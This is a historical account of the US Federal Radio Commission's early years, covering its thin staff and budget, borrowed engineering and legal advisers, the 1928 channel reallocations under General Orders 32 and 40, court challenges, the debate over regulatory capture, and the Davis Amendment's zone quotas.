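In fiscal 1930 the commission had about a sixth less money than the year before and received 23 per cent more applications. Louis Caldwell called the appropriation "grossly inadequate" in March 1930. The shortage was probably worse before February 1930, when Congress added or released $106,000. If the annual total includes that sum, the commission started the fiscal year with about $189,000, little more than half its fiscal 1929 funding.

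Much of the new money went on handling paperwork. The licence division grew from 3 people to 17 in the year to July 1929, and was then slightly larger than either the legal or the engineering division. The filing staff grew from 1 to 6.

The commission measured its workload in "formal matters", which rose much faster than the applications in the table. It counted more than 30,000 in fiscal 1931 and more than 40,000 in fiscal 1932. The 1932 figure was over 320 per employee, about four times the load of 1929. Most of the increase came from amateurs. The Radio Division had been licensing them because the commission lacked the staff and space, but the commission took over the task during fiscal 1931. It received 20,609 amateur applications that year, about two-thirds of the total. An amateur's licence was usually routine, while a dispute between two broadcasters over a channel could take days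 of testimony. Without the amateurs, the load per employee was about the same in 1931 as in 1929, and it fell in 1932.

Extra staff helped the commissioners themselves less, because they still had to approve every licence. In fiscal 1929 they personally ruled on all 6,927 applications, or about 23 a day in a six-day week, and also had 229 hearings. In fiscal 1933 they had more than 41,000 formal matters and only 111 formal meetings, or about 370 matters a meeting, so they cannot have discussed more than a few of them. In fiscal 1932 the commission granted 40,218 applications and denied 260, so for most applicants the commissioners' approval was a formality.

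Hearings took up more of the commissioners' time than routine approvals did. The commissioners held 240 in fiscal 1930, together or individually, and found that this kept them from other work. Examiners took over most hearings that September. By the following June the examiners had almost caught up with their reports, but about 200 more applications were waiting for a hearing.

The commission made one of its largest savings at almost no cost by changing the licence renewal schedule. All broadcasting licences used to expire on the same day, four times a year, and the renewals swamped the staff each time. In April 1931 the commission split the stations into six groups with different expiry dates and doubled the length of a licence to six months. With 612 stations, that meant about 1,200 fewer renewals a year. Applications from broadcasters fell by 1,265 in the next fiscal year, close to the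 expected drop.

### Offices and the last expansion

The commission spent years looking for office space. In 1928 it asked for at least 26 rooms and got 20 in the Interior Department's building, plus three more until November. By that September it had 57 people there. It later had to scatter some divisions over different floors, which caused delays. In July 1930 it moved to the National Press Building, where it had more space but had to pay rent, which came to $44,012 in fiscal 1931, almost a tenth of its spending. Two years after leaving, it moved back to the Interior Department's building and saved $45,185 a year.

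The commission kept economizing in small ways even when its budget was larger. It left many tables out of its third annual report to save money. In 1929 it stopped collecting newspaper articles about radio for the commissioners, because the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, ruled that it could not spend its funds on them. It published a full set of its rules in 1932 and sent them to every licensee, but members of the public had to buy a copy. By then it had lost eight employees in a year, and it wrote that only "extreme efficiency" allowed the rest to keep up.

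The budget nearly doubled in fiscal 1933, mainly because the commission absorbed the Radio Division. President Hoover ordered the transfer on 20 July 1932 under a law passed three weeks earlier. The division's inspectors worked in 20 districts across the country. *Broadcasting* reported that the merger had more than doubled the commission's size, but the staff grew from 124 to 237 over the fiscal year, slightly less than double. The inspection service therefore appears to have been almost as large as the whole commission before the merger. The merger also explains most of the fall in applications per employee, since many of the new staff worked in the field and did not process station applications.

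## Engineers and lawyers borrowed from other bodies

The commission had no legal staff for its first fifteen months and no engineering staff for its first sixteen. It set up a legal division on 25 June 1928 and an engineering division on 1 August. Until then it relied on private engineers who advised it for short periods, and on officials and officers on loan ("on detail") from other parts of the government. The table lists the help that it acknowledged in its first two reports.

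| Lender | Person or service | Work | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Rooms, licence records, district radio supervisors | Office space, inspection, watching for violations | From March 1927 |
| Bureau of Standards, within Commerce | J. H. Dellinger, head of its radio section | Broadcasting plan, short waves | Until he became chief engineer on 1 August 1928 |
| Navy | Captain S. C. Hooper | High-frequency channels | Until 25 July 1928 |
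| Navy | Commander T. A. M. Craven | Assistant to Dellinger | From 27 August 1928 |
| Army Signal Corps | Captain Guy Hill | Technical adviser | From 6 April 1928 |
| Justice Department | Bethuel Webster | Particular hearings and court cases | From time to time |
| Private engineers | John V. L. Hogan, L. E. Whittemore, C. M. Jansky, R. S. McBride, Edgar Felix | Temporary technical advisers | From time to time |

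The Commerce Department gave the commission the most help. The commission's first rooms had belonged to the department's Bureau of Navigation, which had run the government's radio inspections since 1911. The commission also took over the department's licences unchanged. On its first day it extended every ship and amateur licence, and two weeks later it did the same for coastal, point-to-point and experimental stations. As a result, it probably avoided having to process thousands of applications while it dealt with broadcasting.

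The department's district supervisors checked on stations that the commission could not visit. In April 1927, when the commission refused to license 129 stations on the frequencies they had chosen between the regular channels, it told the supervisors to watch for violations. It expected all the stations to move within about ten days. A year later it used the supervisors' reports to help choose 164 stations that would have to justify their licences.

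The Navy helped with the high frequencies, which the commission had largely put off. Commissioners Bullard and Dillon knew the high-frequency services best and had supervised their licences, but both had died by the end of November 1927. Hearings began in January 1928, and the Navy's Hooper studied how to divide the channels. Dellinger helped him prepare the report, according to Radio Broadcast. The commission had almost no general rules for these services until late that spring.

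Webster, a special assistant to the Attorney General, came over from the Justice Department only for individual cases, so the commission had no lawyer for everyday advice. Commissioner Sykes, however, had been a judge. The commission appointed Louis Caldwell general counsel two weeks before the July 1928 hearings on the 164 stations, some of which were likely to sue.

### Pay and industry ties

The government advisers probably cost the commission little, because people on detail normally stay on their own department's payroll. It is less clear who paid the private engineers. The commission described the men who drew up its channel plan as "experts employed by the commission", but its accounts for the year to June 1928 have no entry for consultants. If the commission did pay them, it probably counted their fees as salaries. Otherwise the engineers or their usual employers bore the cost.

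Several of the advisers had a stake in what the commission decided. Jansky taught radio engineering at the University of Minnesota, ran its broadcasting station, which needed a licence from the commission, and took private consulting work, according to a profile published by the Institute of Radio Engineers (1929). In 1929 Whittemore worked for the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, which rented out the lines that linked network stations. Hogan was a consulting radio engineer in New York, and McBride was a consulting engineer in Washington. Felix had represented the magazine Radio Broadcast at the commission's first hearings.

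Caldwell had closer ties to the industry. He attended the 1927 hearings as attorney for the Chicago Tribune, which owned the station WGN. On 23 April 1928 he represented several stations at a hearing on how to redistribute channels, and two months later he was the commission's chief lawyer. The Radio Act's ban on financial interests in radio applied to the commissioners but not to their advisers.

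### The engineers' plan of April 1928

By 30 March 1928, two days after the Davis Amendment became law, a group made up mostly of well-known radio engineers had given the commission a plan for dividing the channels equally among the zones. The group had presumably started work before the bill passed.

The engineers sorted the 90 channels into three classes: exclusive, regional and local. An exclusive channel would carry one station of about 20,000 watts at a time, for listeners in the countryside as well as the city. Stations of about 500 watts would share the regional channels, and stations of about 100 watts would share the local ones. The engineers offered two versions of this plan, and a conference of engineers on 6 April chose the first with some changes.

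| | Example A | Example B | Conference resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive channels | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Regional channels | 36 | 56 | 36 |
| Local channels | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Full-time places, all classes | 240 | 270 | 340 |

A full-time place could go to one station or to several that divided the hours. The conference added 100 places by putting 50 small stations on each local channel instead of 25.

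The engineers designed the plan as much to treat the zones equally as to limit interference. They assigned the exclusive channels to the zones in a fixed rotation: first, fourth, second, fifth, third, then first again. This kept each zone's exclusive channels at least 50 kilocycles apart, as receivers required. Stations on neighbouring channels were therefore in different parts of the country.

The regional channels were harder to assign. Points in the first and second zones were less than 500 miles apart on average, too close for two regional stations to share a channel. The engineers therefore gave 18 channels to the first zone and reused each one in the fifth zone and in either the third or the fourth. They gave the other 18 to the second zone and reused each one in either the third or the fourth. Every zone had room for 18 regional stations, and each channel carried two and a half stations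 on average.

Dellinger, who chaired the conference and wrote the summary, called 50 exclusive channels the minimum for serving people far from any city. The physics was sound, but the number partly reflected a choice about whom to serve. Example B also met the legal requirement as the engineers understood it. It had 30 more full-time places than Example A and 20 fewer long-distance stations, so it would have served towns better and farms worse. The engineers settled the question by passing a resolution that Example A gave the "maximum obtainable radio service".

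Support for the plan was also less independent than it looked. The Institute of Radio Engineers sent a report in favour of the 50 exclusive channels, but Dellinger and Whittemore, who were already advising the commission, made up half of its four-man committee. The chairman, R. H. Marriott, was a consulting engineer. The fourth member, C. W. Horn, worked for Westinghouse, whose Pittsburgh station KDKA already had 50,000 watts and was an obvious candidate for an exclusive channel.

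Representative Ewin Davis, who had written the amendment, could not attend and sent a letter objecting to the plan. He thought it had too many high-power stations and wanted no station to exceed 10,000 watts. He also argued that network stations could all broadcast the same programme on one frequency, "in spite of the statements of interested engineers to the contrary". Davis was wrong about what transmitters could do in 1928, when engineers had synchronised stations only in experiments, but he had reason to ask who employed the engineers.

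### The broadcasters' reply

The radio industry asked for its own hearing, which the commission held on 23 April. The National Association of Broadcasters and two associations of manufacturers and dealers submitted a joint memorandum. They accepted the engineers' aims and agreed that the country should eventually have fewer stations, but they wanted to change as little as possible at first.

Their method was to choose a number of stations and give each zone a fifth of it. They considered three totals:

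- 550 stations, or 110 for each zone, which would clear the most channels but close many stations;
- about 700, or 140 for each zone, roughly the number already on the air;
- 1,040, or 208 for each zone, which would raise every other zone to the level of the Midwest.

They rejected the last and favoured 700, with a gradual move towards 550. Even this would have cut the Midwest from 210 stations to 140.

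Dellinger replied that the associations had divided up licences and power without working out how either depended on frequency and hours. Seven hundred stations would interfere badly if they all broadcast at once, and the memorandum did not specify how many would do so. At the hearing, one of the proposal's supporters conceded that listeners outside each station's local area could expect no service. Dellinger took this to mean that the proposal would leave rural listeners no better off.

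He also thought the broadcasters had misunderstood how many stations the engineers' plan would close. If every regional and local station broadcast for half the day, the plan had room for 50 exclusive, 180 regional and 400 local stations, 630 in all. Radio Broadcast, which was not neutral because of its connection with Felix, published a version with 685 stations, in which some of the small ones had only a third of the hours. Most owners could have kept their licences, though many would have lost airtime and the advertising that went with it.

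Dellinger's criticism applied less to Louis Raycroft of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, who had set out a procedure. Of the 39 stations with permission to use 5,000 watts or more, he judged 28 good enough for exclusive channels. Under his plan, the commission could keep those 28 in place and move about 58 other stations off their channels. It could clear more channels later, when other stations had earned them.

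The commission settled on 40 exclusive channels at the end of August, between Raycroft's 28 and the engineers' 50. Dellinger, by then its chief engineer, wrote an analysis of the allocation, which had ten fewer exclusive channels than he had called the minimum. The engineers had prepared their advice in days, but the commission took five months to decide, during which several complete plans failed to win a majority of the commissioners.

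### Short stays and divided loyalties

The commission could borrow better engineers than it could easily have hired. In 1929 the government was advertising for radio engineers at $2,600 to $4,600 a year, and even the top of that range was less than half a commissioner's salary. Congress did not authorise a chief engineer at $10,000 until that December.

The institute's advice on frequency drift shows both how useful borrowed experts were and why the commission needed staff of its own. A commissioner without technical help might have tried to reduce the whistle between stations by halving the permitted drift of 500 cycles. The institute advised against any partial reduction of this kind, presumably because it would only have lowered the pitch. A stricter limit would be worthwhile once transmitters could keep within about 25 cycles, which the institute expected in two or three years. This was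 good engineering, and it also spared station owners the cost of new equipment in the meantime. The commission had no engineering staff to judge whether the owners' interests had influenced the advice.

The same few advisers also served in several roles. Dellinger, Hogan and Jansky, who had already been advising the commission, testified as expert witnesses on 23 July 1928 about how many stations could broadcast at once. The commission applied their evidence to the case of every station that had been fighting for its licence that month. Dellinger became the commission's chief engineer nine days after testifying.

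Government advisers could have divided loyalties too. The Navy was a large user of high frequencies, and Hooper was helping to decide how many of them private companies could use. He may have been fair, but he was going back to a service that needed channels, and in July 1928 he left the commission to take charge of naval communications. At the end of October the commission still said it could not give the high frequencies proper attention until it had finished with broadcasting.

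The first heads of the new divisions did not stay long either. Dellinger had left by the time his paper on the commission's engineering appeared in August 1929. Radio Broadcast reported that when Webster resigned as general counsel, his assistant Paul Segal left too, and both went into private law practice in Washington. Jansky might have returned as a commissioner, and Radio Broadcast welcomed his nomination in early 1929, but the seat went to Charles Saltzman.

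Because so many people passed through, the commission needed good files, but it was slow to create them. Its third report, in late 1929, was the first to describe a file showing every change in a station's location, power, frequency, hours and ownership. The commission had also started a register of applications in the order they arrived. By then it had moved most of the country's stations at least once. Its legal division had become permanent, with separate sections for litigation, hearings, research, complaints and licences.

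The commission kept using outside help after it had engineers of its own. Dellinger wrote in 1929 that studies by the institute's broadcasting committee were leading to new regulations on matters such as how close powerful transmitters could stand to cities and how much more power a station could use by day than at night. The commission could now check this advice itself. In September 1929 it made Commissioner William Starbuck responsible for relations with the Army, the Navy, the Bureau of Standards and other bodies that dealt with radio.

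### Licences in the commission, inspectors in Commerce

The commission still depended on the Commerce Department to find out what stations were doing. The department's inspection service had also begun short of money. Arthur Batcheller, the government's radio supervisor in New York, wrote in his history of the service for the Institute of Radio Engineers that the 1911 plan called for four inspectors, but the department appointed two because Congress did not authorise enough money. One of them, William Terrell, was head of the service by 1927, when it became the Radio Division.

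By 1929 the division had nine districts and six test cars equipped to measure stations' frequencies and signal strength. It was also planning a monitoring station in Nebraska. Besides monitoring broadcasters, its inspectors tested ships' radio equipment before they sailed, examined and licensed operators, and tracked down interference.

Licence applications went through the Radio Division to the commission, where clerks at three desks recorded them. The commission sent applications for aircraft stations back to Commerce, whose airways division had to certify them. After the commissioners had decided, any licence went out through the Radio Division again. The commission created a special desk to track where applications were.

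Batcheller admitted that it was often difficult to separate the Radio Division's work from the commission's. The division reported to the Secretary of Commerce on most matters and to the commission on some. It made inspections at the commission's request, in addition to its own programme. Both Batcheller and the commission described their cooperation as excellent, though neither was likely to criticise the other in print.

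Even with full cooperation, the commission could not decide how much to spend on enforcing its rules. It called frequency stability the most important subject of technical regulation and had limited drift since April 1927. But in the spring of 1929, the division's field offices were still waiting for new frequency standards, the instruments they needed for accurate checks. The engineers' 1928 plan had also assumed that the division's staff would test whether each station met the technical requirements of its class.

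The split ended because Congress wanted to save money. On 30 June 1932 President Hoover signed Public Law 212, an appropriation act for the legislative branch that also contained economy measures. It authorised him to move the Radio Division into the commission by executive order, as the National Association of Broadcasters' *Broadcasters' News Bulletin* (1932) reported two days later. Some of the commission's staff had been dreading the economy bill because one clause would send them back to cheaper offices. In May one official told the Heinl Report (1932) that the commission was "for the first time, a smoothly working machine". He was arguing against the office move, but his remark suggests that the commission had taken a long time to settle down.

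*Executive Order 5892* (Hoover, 1932), issued on 20 July, abolished the Radio Division and transferred its duties, staff, records, property and unspent money to the commission. The department's radio rules stayed in force until the commission changed them, and employees who moved kept their grade and pay.

The law required the dismissal of everyone in either body who was "not indispensable to the service". It left the President to decide which of the division's employees the commission needed. Hoover transferred them all and told the commission to make the dismissals. The commission also had to return to the Treasury any of the division's money it did not need.

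## What the commission decided and whom it favoured

The commission made its biggest decisions between March 1927 and November 1928, years before it had inspectors of its own. In those twenty months it moved nearly every broadcasting station in the country to a new channel at least once, moved most of them twice, and ended about one licence in ten. Large stations got the best channels, and historians still disagree about why.

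### Clearing the dial in 1927

The first removals took little judgement. Forty-one American stations were on or too close to the six Canadian channels, and the commission ordered them off without hearings. It could point to an understanding with Canada, and it didn't have to compare the stations' programmes.

From 24 April 1927, anyone broadcasting without a licence risked a fine of up to $5,000 and five years in prison. The commission had not had time to judge the applications, so it gave a temporary permit to every broadcaster who held a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, including those who had come on the air during the breakdown. It used the permits to move the 129 stations operating between the regular channels back onto regular ones. The commission explained in its first report that it also used them to limit power, with deeper cuts for some transmitters in crowded residential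 districts.

The commission announced the full reassignment on 24 May and put it into effect on 15 June. Its information came from sworn answers to a questionnaire and reports from the Commerce Department's supervisors. Commissioner Orestes Caldwell compared the work to restacking a lumber bin, which holds more when the boards are stacked neatly. The reassignment helped inside the cities, where the commission could put local stations 50 kilocycles apart. It could not stop the whistles between distant stations sharing a channel, because the 698 stations still licensed that July averaged almost eight to a channel.

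Five commissioners and a few clerks managed this in only three months, partly by putting off the hardest question, which was which stations should close. The commission had said that at least 400 stations would have to close before interference could end. By June 1928, 47 had given up their licences voluntarily and the commission had permitted 32 new stations, many in the South, for a net loss of 15.

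Stations that disliked their new assignments could ask for a hearing. In the first month or so, 12 stations asked for a different channel, always at a lower frequency, probably because many receivers still tuned the top of the band badly. The commission told anyone who wanted a better assignment to name the station that should give way, which protected stations already on the channel. Only one request succeeded, from WLWL in New York, which belonged to the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order.

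The commission learned more when its members travelled. In about two months in the winter of 1927–28, Harold Lafount covered 8,206 miles in the West and interviewed people from 102 of his zone's 122 stations. The commission then changed many western assignments from 1 March 1928 and wrote in its second report that reception there had improved vastly. However, the commission was judging its own work, and the West had fewer listeners and more room than any other zone.

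Elsewhere the whistling interference got worse as winter approached. In General Order 19 of 14 November 1927, the commission set out to clear 25 channels between 600 and 1,000 kilocycles. It gave the stations there until the end of the year to remove the interference themselves, whether by sharing time, reducing power, controlling their frequencies better or any other means. If they could not agree, it would hold hearings to decide which stations stayed.

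This was a cheap way to regulate, since the stations would do most of the work. But a station lost part of its evening audience if it gave way and risked only a hearing if it refused. The commission ordered some changes itself from 1 December and published a list showing which channels were cleared and which were not. In March 1928 Congress passed the quota law, which led the commission to start again.

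### 164 stations in two weeks

On 25 May 1928, under General Order 32, the commission wrote to 164 stations saying it could not conclude from their applications that renewing their licences would serve the public interest. The stations had about six weeks to prepare for a hearing in Washington. Ninety-one were in the Midwest, the most crowded zone, and none were in the South.

About 110 stations appeared and another 14 or so sent affidavits. After the first day, the commissioners split into two panels, one under Ira Robinson and one under Eugene Sykes, and sat late into almost every evening. They started on 9 July and finished by 20 July. Each panel heard an average of five or six stations a day, which left less than two hours for each even in a ten-hour day. Each panel then had to study the evidence the other had heard, while three of the five commissioners were also working on a new national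 plan. The commission entered all its decisions in the week beginning 20 August.

| Outcome under General Order 32 | Stations |
|---|---|
| No adverse action | 81 |
| Substantial cut in power | 12 |
| Probation | 4 |
| Kept on after a merger | 5 |
| Deleted by decision of the commission | 26 |
| Deleted because the owner defaulted | 32 |
| Deleted after the owner surrendered the licence | 4 |
| **Total** | **164** |

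The commission did not have to weigh evidence for more than half of the 62 deletions, because the owners had given up or had not responded. Of the roughly 128 stations that made a case, including four that first defaulted and then won a reprieve, about one in five lost its licence.

Even the figure of 26 overstates how much the commission did to reduce interference. Only about 11 of the 26 were separate stations that it simply closed. Most of the others merged with a neighbour or were second licences for a service that another station already provided. Two of the 11 were not using transmitters of their own. WAIZ in Appleton, Wisconsin, had burned down months earlier, and KFQA in St. Louis sent its programmes out through another station.

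Distance from Washington probably affected which stations defended themselves. In the second zone, which ran from Virginia to Michigan, 3 of the 31 cited stations defaulted. The figures were 6 of 36 in the Northeast, 24 of 91 in the Midwest and 3 of 5 in the West. A fourth western owner surrendered his licence, leaving only one of the five stations. The western numbers are small, and some of the absent stations may hardly have been operating. Owners could send an affidavit instead of travelling, but a shop or school with a 50-watt transmitter had little to spend on a long train journey, a hotel and a lawyer.

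The commission could have travelled to the stations, as Henry Bellows did when he held a week of public hearings in Denver in September 1927. In June 1928, Sykes and Sam Pickard met broadcasters in Chicago, Des Moines, Lincoln and Kansas City to discuss mergers and time-sharing, but the commission kept the formal hearings in Washington.

Two hours was enough to find out whether a station had a working transmitter and kept a regular schedule. The commission closed WNAL in Omaha largely because it had no regular schedule. The commissioners hardly had time to judge what listeners would lose if a station closed. They refused to admit the thousands of letters and petitions that owners brought, although they let owners state how many they had and name prominent supporters. They made no specific charges, since the law required the applicant to prove its case. They published their interpretation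 of the public interest standard on 23 August, a month after the last hearing, so owners argued their cases without it.

The commission's files were also incomplete. The commission put WRAK in Erie, Pennsylvania, on probation for 30 days because its owner was using the station to trade insults with the owner of the town's other station. It admitted that it would have cited the other station too if it had known in May what it had learned by August.

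Under the August statement, the commission judged stations against one another. Because channels were scarce, the stations that gave the least service had to make way for those that gave the most. The commission would consider an applicant's past record and financial responsibility. In big cities it marked down stations that mostly played phonograph records, which listeners could buy for themselves, and preferred those that paid for original programmes. It also doubted that a low-power station belonged in a large city, because it reached a small area and spoiled its channel for everyone else in the city. Nearly all of these rules helped stations with money, though each had a sensible reason.

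Some small and unpopular stations survived, however. The commission renewed the licence of WEVD, the Socialist Party's station in New York, and said it had favoured stations that represented substantial political or religious minorities even when their programmes were weak. The largest station it closed was WMBB-WOK near Chicago, a 5,000-watt station owned by a mortgage company. Chicago already had about 15 stations with at least that much power.

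### General Order 40 and Robinson's dissent

In General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, the commission divided the 90 available channels into classes. Most of the classes resembled those the engineers had proposed in April.

| Channels | Use | Power limit (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Clear channels, eight to a zone, for distant and rural listeners | 25,000, with trials at 50,000 |
| 35 | Regional channels, usually with two or three stations each | 1,000 |
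| 5 | Regional channels open to all five zones | 1,000 |
| 4 | High-power regional channels for two or more zones | 5,000 |
| 6 | Local channels open to all five zones | 100 |

Clear channels were supposed to carry one station at a time at night, although on several of them two stations took turns. About 250 stations, more than a third of the country's total, shared the six local channels, which made up a fifteenth of all channels.

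The commission agreed on the classes only after a majority had agreed on where the existing stations would go. It conceded that it had adjusted the plan to suit the stations already on the air. This made the plan easier to carry out and gave those stations an advantage before anyone had applied.

Robinson, the chairman, cast the only vote against. He read the quota law as a policy to follow gradually, as applications came in, not as an order to rearrange the whole band at once. His colleagues thought it required immediate equality. Both readings had some support in the text, since Congress had told the commission to "make and maintain" an equal allocation but only "when and in so far as there are applications therefor".

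Robinson also thought the plan gave some stations too much power, and wanted a limit of 10,000 watts. Signal strength rises with the square root of power, so at a given distance a 25,000-watt station is about 1.6 times as strong as a 10,000-watt one, and a 50,000-watt station about 2.2 times. More power helps remote farms and does not cause whistles on a channel with only one station. It also makes the station more valuable to advertisers and harder for a small competitor to match. Robinson's gradual approach would have given the commission time to test each change, but rural listeners would have put up with the whistles for longer.

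The commission announced the assignments on 10 September, revised them in October and put them into effect at 3 a.m. on 11 November. Stations had two months to adjust their equipment and could test their new frequencies after midnight. The commission planned to hear complaints in the last month before the change and received fewer than it expected.

The evidence on reception afterwards is favourable but thin. In December 1928 the trade magazine Radio Retailing concluded from a survey that the situation was much better on the whole, though some problems remained. Commissioner Caldwell had edited the magazine before his appointment, so it was not a neutral source.

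The commission had predicted excellent reception on 80 per cent of the channels, or 72 of them, which looks too high. Only 40 were clear channels, so at least 32 shared channels would also have had to work well. Dellinger's working figures required 1,800 miles between two 1,000-watt stations on the same channel, and three stations could hardly all be that far from one another within the United States. Listeners to the clear channels gained most, while many others still had good reception only near the transmitter.

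Sorting stations contributed more to the improvement than closing them did. In 1931 the country still had 612 broadcasting stations, only 120 fewer than in early 1927, although the commission had once called a reduction of 400 the minimum.

### The courts

General Electric won the most important early case against the new plan. It owned both WGY in Schenectady, New York, and KGO in Oakland. The commission had assigned WGY's channel to the western zone as a clear channel for KGO, and had cut WGY's evening hours so that the two stations would not interfere. In February 1929 the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia found this unreasonable and ordered the commission to restore WGY's full hours.

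The ruling exposed a weakness in the plan, because a court could give hours back to one station without having to find room for the others. In May 1930 the Supreme Court refused to review the case. It held that, because the appeals court's judges could still decide licences afresh, that court had acted as a higher licensing authority instead of as a court. That July Congress limited appeals to questions of law and required the judges to accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

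Smaller stations did worse in court. WTRL in Midland Park, New Jersey, was the only station to use the ordinary appeal against a decision under General Order 32, and it lost. Two Chicago stations, WCRW and WEDC, sued in federal court there after the commission cut their power from 500 watts to 100. They argued that the Radio Act was unconstitutional, but the judge upheld it and refused to suspend the cuts. The owner of WMBB-WOK also fought its closure in the federal courts and lost. These stations had weaker cases than WGY as well as smaller budgets, so the results do not prove that the courts favoured large companies. In May 1933 the Supreme Court ruled for the commission in the Nelson Brothers case, which was about the quotas.

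### The dispute over capture

The economist Thomas Hazlett argues in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that the large broadcasters wanted this system and got it. His account is a theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public.

Hazlett starts with a case from the breakdown of 1926, in which the Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, sued a rival that had moved to a nearby frequency. An Illinois judge ruled that WGN had acquired a right by using its frequency first and investing in it, and told the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. The commission chose the same spacing for city stations the following spring. Hazlett argues that if other courts had followed, stations would have owned their frequencies and could have sued anyone who interfered, so nobody would have needed to decide which broadcasters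 served the public.

In a 1927 speech to the League of Women Voters, Bellows called that choice "a rather appalling responsibility". In a working paper, Hazlett (1987) separates the choice from the technical problem of defining which frequencies stations can use without interference. Someone has to define those rights, but the government can then sell them to the highest bidder. He argues that politicians combined the two tasks because licensing gave them influence over broadcasters that the Constitution denied them over newspapers.

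His evidence about the industry is more direct. At a national radio conference in 1925, broadcasters asked the government to issue no more licences, to stop dividing time between stations and to leave the channels as they were. The conference also rejected an extension of the band to 2,000 kilocycles, which would have enlarged it by about half. The new National Association of Broadcasters proposed a licensing test based on public need, with "due consideration" for existing stations. In April 1927 the commission refused to widen the band, which kept channels scarce and licences valuable.

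The media historian Robert McChesney, writing from the left, reached a verdict similar to Hazlett's. Both think commercial broadcasters gained at the public's expense, though Hazlett would have preferred a market in frequencies and McChesney, in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy*, wanted a strong non-commercial sector. The results of General Order 40 give them some support. In one tally, network affiliates held 21 of 24 clear-channel places, presumably not counting many of the channels that carried more than one station. Many educational stations ended up with daytime hours or a share of another station's channel.

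Moss and Decker (2013), in *Capturing History*, object to how economists have read the 1927 record. The economist George Stigler had advised inferring a policy's purpose from who gained by it, but it is circular to then use the case as evidence of capture. Moss and Decker instead looked at what people had asked for in 1927. They found that every major interest, from manufacturers to listeners, opposed a wider band, though broadcasters, the supposed captors, were among the least united.

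Manufacturers had their own reason to oppose widening the broadcast band. Stations on new frequencies could have made existing receivers obsolete, according to an article in ProMarket. Listeners who had already bought receivers had the same reason to oppose it.

The commission's first report partly supports the critics. It recorded "united opposition" to a wider band at the spring hearings, but most of the 46 participants it named came from companies, trade groups or the engineering profession. The 3,000 letters and telegrams that Ira Grimshaw of the Commerce Department spent weeks reading were more revealing, and many came from listeners. The writers regularly asked the commission to separate big stations from little ones, give the better stations more range and better frequencies, and show no mercy to "pirates". People who write to regulators are not typical, and some broadcasters later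 recruited their listeners to write. Still, many listeners were asking for something close to General Order 40 more than a year before the commission adopted it.

A second objection is that Congress understood the alternative of private ownership of frequencies and had a public reason for rejecting it. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, argue that lawmakers turned it down because they feared that a few companies would control political debate. Hazlett (2014), in an article on the Communications Act of 1934, replies that Congress re-enacted the 1927 law after seven years of results, so it must have intended them. The re-enactment is good evidence that Congress found the outcome acceptable, but it does not show which part Congress valued.

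The critics are persuasive about the width of the band, but that was only one of the commission's decisions. Hazlett also writes that the commission immediately protected the major broadcasters and eliminated marginal competitors and new entry. That description fits 1928 better than 1927, when the commission kept nearly everyone on the air, although it did tell several hundred would-be broadcasters that it had no room for them.

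### Scarce staff or intent

The shortage of staff explains much of what happened under General Order 32. The commission could not send people out to listen, so it had to judge stations by what they could prove about themselves, and large stations had better records, equipment and lawyers. It could also easily check whether a station was solvent and kept to a schedule, but finding out how much a town valued its 50-watt station would have taken far more work. Poor results then made the shortage worse. Radio Broadcast complained in 1929 that the commission's failure to tackle its problems aggressively, along with meddling by Congress, made it hard to recruit people who knew the field.

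The shortage of money and staff explains the clear channels less well. The commission chose them after months of engineering advice, while Robinson and Representative Ewin Davis argued against high power. A larger engineering staff would probably have recommended at least as many, since the April plan had 50. By June 1933 the commission had more than seven times the staff of July 1928, yet large stations still held the clear channels. This comparison is not conclusive, because taking a channel from an established station meant a fight with its owner and its listeners.

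The commission's dealings with the networks suggest that it favoured a type of station more than it sought to enrich particular companies. In General Order 43, in September 1928, it tried to stop clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other from carrying the same network programmes for more than an hour each evening. Listeners protested so strongly that it postponed the rule until February 1929. It also denied favouring network stations and pointed out that many had joined a network only after they got a good assignment. It gave the example of WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, which joined a network soon after the commission raised its evening power from 250 to 1,000 watts to give President Coolidge good reception at his summer home.

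Personal ties still leave some room for suspicion. Louis Caldwell represented the Chicago Tribune before the commission in 1927, and he was the commission's general counsel when it gave the Tribune's WGN a clear channel. But WGN already used that frequency, and the commission made it absorb two other licences held by the same interests. The commission's rules would have favoured a rich, well-equipped station like WGN whoever its lawyer had been.

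## The Davis Amendment and the regional quota system

Southern and western lawmakers had complained for months that the commission favoured large stations in the East. They backed an amendment by Representative Ewin Davis, a Tennessee Democrat, which Congress passed in March 1928. It ordered the commission to treat the five zones equally, so the commission gave each zone eight clear channels that year. The amendment stayed in force for eight years, but the commission never fully complied with it.

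### Why the South and West wanted equal shares

The figures below are for 30 June 1928, three months after the amendment became law but before the commission reallocated stations to comply with it. The station and power totals come from the commission, and the last two columns show its power totals divided by its population and area figures.

| Zone | Stations | Total power (watts) | Watts per 1,000 people | Watts per square mile |
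|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Northeast) | 128 | 228,135 | 8.3 | 1.77 |
| Second (Pennsylvania and Virginia to Michigan) | 112 | 109,990 | 3.9 | 0.44 |
| Third (South) | 116 | 59,535 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| Fourth (Midwest) | 206 | 162,805 | 6.1 | 0.25 |
| Fifth (West) | 134 | 67,145 | 6.0 | 0.04 |

The South had slightly more people than the Northeast but only about a quarter of the power, even after the commission had let some southern stations increase theirs. The West had plenty of power for its population, but its stations had to cover nearly half the country.

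The commission denied that it had discriminated against the South. In a letter published in August 1927, its chairman, Admiral Bullard, wrote that the South already had too few stations when the commission took over and had sent in fewer applications than the other zones. He was probably right, but southerners had little hope of getting more stations while the channels were full and the commission was keeping nearly every existing station on the air.

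Commissioner Sykes, himself a southerner, explained to a House committee why the commission had not closed more stations. If it had refused 150 or 200 licences, he said, lawsuits and injunctions would have tied up almost the whole broadcast band. His testimony appears in *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, a study of the politics behind the law.

The commission's request for a second year gave its critics their chance. At the hearings, Davis asked Sykes whether the commission needed wording that nobody could dispute. Sykes said he would be delighted to have it, and Davis promised to supply it.

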